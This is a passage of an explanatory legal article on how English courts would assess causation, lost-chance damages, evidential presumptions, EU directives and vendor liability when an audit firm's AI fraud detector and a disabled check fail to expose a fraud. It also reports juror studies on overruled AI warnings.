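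English law largely prevents the firm from arguing that its own reviewer was so credulous that no flag would have made a difference. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a child who was struggling to breathe. The House of Lords accepted that a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that it would then have made a second negligent mistake. If three of the eight reviewers who accepted the manager's explanation were negligent in doing so, the court should count them as if they had asked for evidence. The follow-up probability becomes 15/20, or 0.75, and the probability for the first claim rises to 0.60.

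### Damages for a lost chance

Some claimants can recover for losing a chance of a better outcome. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors had failed to warn a client about a gap in its protection when it bought a business. Nobody could be sure that the seller would have agreed to better terms. The Court of Appeal held that when a loss depends on what a third party would have done, the claimant needs to prove only a real or substantial chance that the third party would have acted in the claimant's favour. The damages then reflect the size of that chance.

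| | Chance of exposing the fraud | Damages if all or nothing | Damages for a lost chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested detector | 0.48 | £0 | £1.44m |
| Switched-off check | 0.60 | £3m | £1.8m |

The retailer cannot simply choose the third column for one claim and the second for the other. Both uncertain steps concern the firm's own tool and staff, and courts normally use the balance of probabilities to decide what a defendant would have done. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords also refused to compensate a patient whose chance of surviving cancer had fallen from 42% to 25% after a late diagnosis.

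The lost-chance rule fits better at a later stage. Suppose the retailer could have prevented the £3m loss only if its bank had frozen an account in time, and there was a 70% chance that the bank would have done so. The court would first decide whether the audit would have exposed the fraud. On the second claim, it would find that it would have, treat the exposure as certain and award 70% of £3m, or £2.1m.

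### When nobody can explain the score

The second claim succeeds without an explanation of the 0.42, because a fixed rule would have caught the entries. The first claim needs evidence about how a different tool would have behaved, which opacity can make hard to obtain.

The UKJT's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is not binding, though lawyers expect judges to consult it. The taskforce accepted that opacity makes causation harder to prove but, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), considered the difficulties "neither more severe nor different in kind" from those in other fields. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that certainty about causation might have to wait until courts decide cases. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had raised similar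 concerns in its 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law* but recommended no changes.

Experiments can fill some of the gaps. The taskforce expects experts to rerun systems with altered inputs, much as the investigators did with the frozen detector. These tests depend on the records. A party to an English claim generally has to disclose relevant documents even if they harm its case, and the court can order outsiders, such as a vendor, to produce theirs. Enyo Law advises lawyers to find out early whether logs and test records exist and how to preserve them.

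A missing record may help the claimant. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that, under *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a judge treats the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically when the defendant's own breach has made something hard to prove. The taskforce suggests that this could apply when a professional should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable. The retailer would have to show that the firm had a duty to keep the missing record. That is difficult for the detector's trained weights, because the FRC's list of documents does not specifically mention them. It should be easier if the team failed to record why it had switched off a check.

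Courts can sometimes infer negligence from an accident itself, under the rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The classic example is a heavy sack that falls from a warehouse onto a passer-by. An undetected fraud is weaker evidence of negligence, because competent audits miss some frauds, and even a detector working normally can miss all 400 similar entries.

English law has other exceptions to the but-for test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and it was scientifically impossible to identify whose fibres had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Mandagere reports that the taskforce thinks a court might take a similar approach when a black box's behaviour is impossible to reconstruct. However, courts have kept the exception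 narrow, and the retailer's main uncertainty is how a human reviewer would have reacted.

The other doctrine, material contribution to damage, applies when several wrongdoers contribute to one harm. Summaries of the taskforce's view describe it differently. Mills & Reeve refers to harm that would have occurred anyway, so no single contribution is a but-for cause. Mishcon de Reya refers to contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. The difference would matter if the vendor's carelessness and the audit firm's would each have hidden the fraud alone, because each would then be sufficient and fall outside Mishcon de Reya's description.

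### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* explains that, before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to prove that the machine had operated properly. Parliament repealed that section, and the presumption replaced it.

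The Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting system. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* puts the number of wrongful convictions at more than 700. The defendants could point to the shortfalls but had no access to the system that produced them. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that the presumption that a computer was working correctly also applies in civil claims, and that it places the burden on the party least able to obtain the evidence.

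The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025 and warned that having to prove every device reliable could slow down trials. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew it after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot expected the minister to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests. A change to the criminal rules would not by itself alter a claim for damages.

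The presumption would do little to protect the firm from either of the retailer's claims. It supports only the conclusion that the detector calculated 0.42 as its makers intended, and the retailer can accept that while arguing that the firm was careless to rely on the result. The presumption would matter more if the retailer alleged a hidden fault, such as software that had swapped days and months, and could not inspect the program to prove it.

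### What the EU's new rules cover

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts the English approach with the EU's, which relies more on legislation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

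The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. Courts must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety requirements, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, courts must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.

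Another presumption applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. Htin describes it as if the difficulty alone were enough. The defendant may rebut any of the presumptions.

None of this helps the retailer or its investors. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes companies. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. An individual shareholder who lost savings is a natural person but has suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property. According to the preamble, such loss does not trigger liability under the directive. Any claim for investors' audit losses therefore depends on national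 law.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, came closer. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because no agreement was in sight, and completed the withdrawal that October. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. In the retailer's first claim, this would have changed the 0.8 to 1 and raised the result from 0.48 to 0.60, unless the firm rebutted the presumption. But the preamble excluded cases in which the system had only informed a person who then decided what to do, and the firm would have argued that an audit was such a case.

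### Recovering the money from a vendor

If the firm had licensed the detector, it would want the vendor to pay part of the damages. Enyo Law reports the taskforce's view that contracts will remain the main way to divide liability among the companies that build and use AI. In *AI*, a law firm's article on the future of audit, Jones and Highley (2026) expect vendors to exclude liability in their standard terms, leaving it with the auditors.

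If the licence caps the vendor's liability at one year's fee of £150,000, a firm that owes the retailer £3m would recover at most 5% of that from the vendor. English courts can strike down an unreasonable cap in a business's standard terms, but they may be less willing to do so for an audit firm that negotiated with lawyers. The firm has less freedom than the vendor to limit its own liability. Under the Companies Act 2006, an agreement to limit an auditor's liability to the company needs shareholder approval, can cover only one financial year, and cannot reduce that liability below what is fair and reasonable.

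The firm could instead seek a contribution from the vendor under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the vendor is itself liable to the injured party for the same damage. Mills & Reeve describes this route for an NHS trust that has to compensate a patient because a developer's diagnostic tool was faulty. A developer may well owe a duty to a patient whom its tool could physically harm, but a vendor that has never dealt with the retailer and has caused only financial loss may owe the retailer nothing. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) also covers the taskforce's new analysis of such duties.

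Strict liability does not solve this problem in the UK, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective goods, and the taskforce thinks that most software supplied on its own falls outside the Act.

### How jurors react to an overruled machine

English judges usually hear claims against auditors without a jury, but US juries can decide them. Researchers have tested how an AI system's involvement affects jurors' views, and the best evidence comes from medicine.

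In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to consider a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI system had found.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI system missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
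| The AI system had found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overruling a correct warning, and making the same mistake as the machine gave little protection. They tended to be more lenient when the researchers told them how often the system raised false alarms, because a doctor then had a better reason to doubt it.

In an earlier experiment about medical treatment, following the machine's advice did more to reduce the risk of liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 US adults read about a doctor whose patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the risk.

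Evidence on auditors is thinner. Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Reduce the Effect of Independence Conflicts on Audit Firm Liability?*, found that using AI could weaken the effect of an audit firm's conflict of interest on jurors' judgements of negligence. The study concerns suspicion about the auditor's motives and does not test how jurors judge an auditor who overrules a correct flag. If the radiology results carried over, the fact that the detector raised no flag would do little to excuse the firm in the invented case. The switched-off check might hurt the firm's defence more, since jurors could conclude that the team had chosen not to receive a warning.

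### Whether the defendant should have to disprove causation

The main argument for shifting the burden is that the defendant has the evidence. The retailer cannot inspect a tool it never owned, and requiring it to prove how the tool would have behaved rewards firms for keeping poor records. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2023) works through cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, and concludes that the law should ease the burden on victims. Htin proposes that negligence be presumed when a harm is unexplained, unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised standard. He argues that building in safeguards once costs less than having every user compensate for their absence.

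However, audits differ from accidents in which a machine injures someone. The auditor did not commit the fraud, and the person who did may have forged the documents. A presumption that applied to every unexplained miss would come close to making auditors insure their clients against fraud, although they promise only reasonable assurance. Audit fees would rise to cover the risk. Smaller firms, which Jones and Highley describe as waiting to see how the technology develops, would have another reason to wait. Petrin also doubts that many cases leave nobody answerable, because investigators can usually trace harm from AI to a failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision.

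A general shift would also address the wrong uncertainty in the retailer's case. The network's behaviour is opaque, but experts can test it if the firm kept a copy. The 0.6 is harder to establish. It describes how people would have responded to a manager's explanation, and the firm has no special knowledge of that. There is a stronger case for a narrower rule, under which a firm that should have kept a record and did not must disprove only what the record could have shown. A firm that deleted its test results would then have to prove that better testing would not have produced a flag, while the retailer would still have to prove that somebody would have acted on it.
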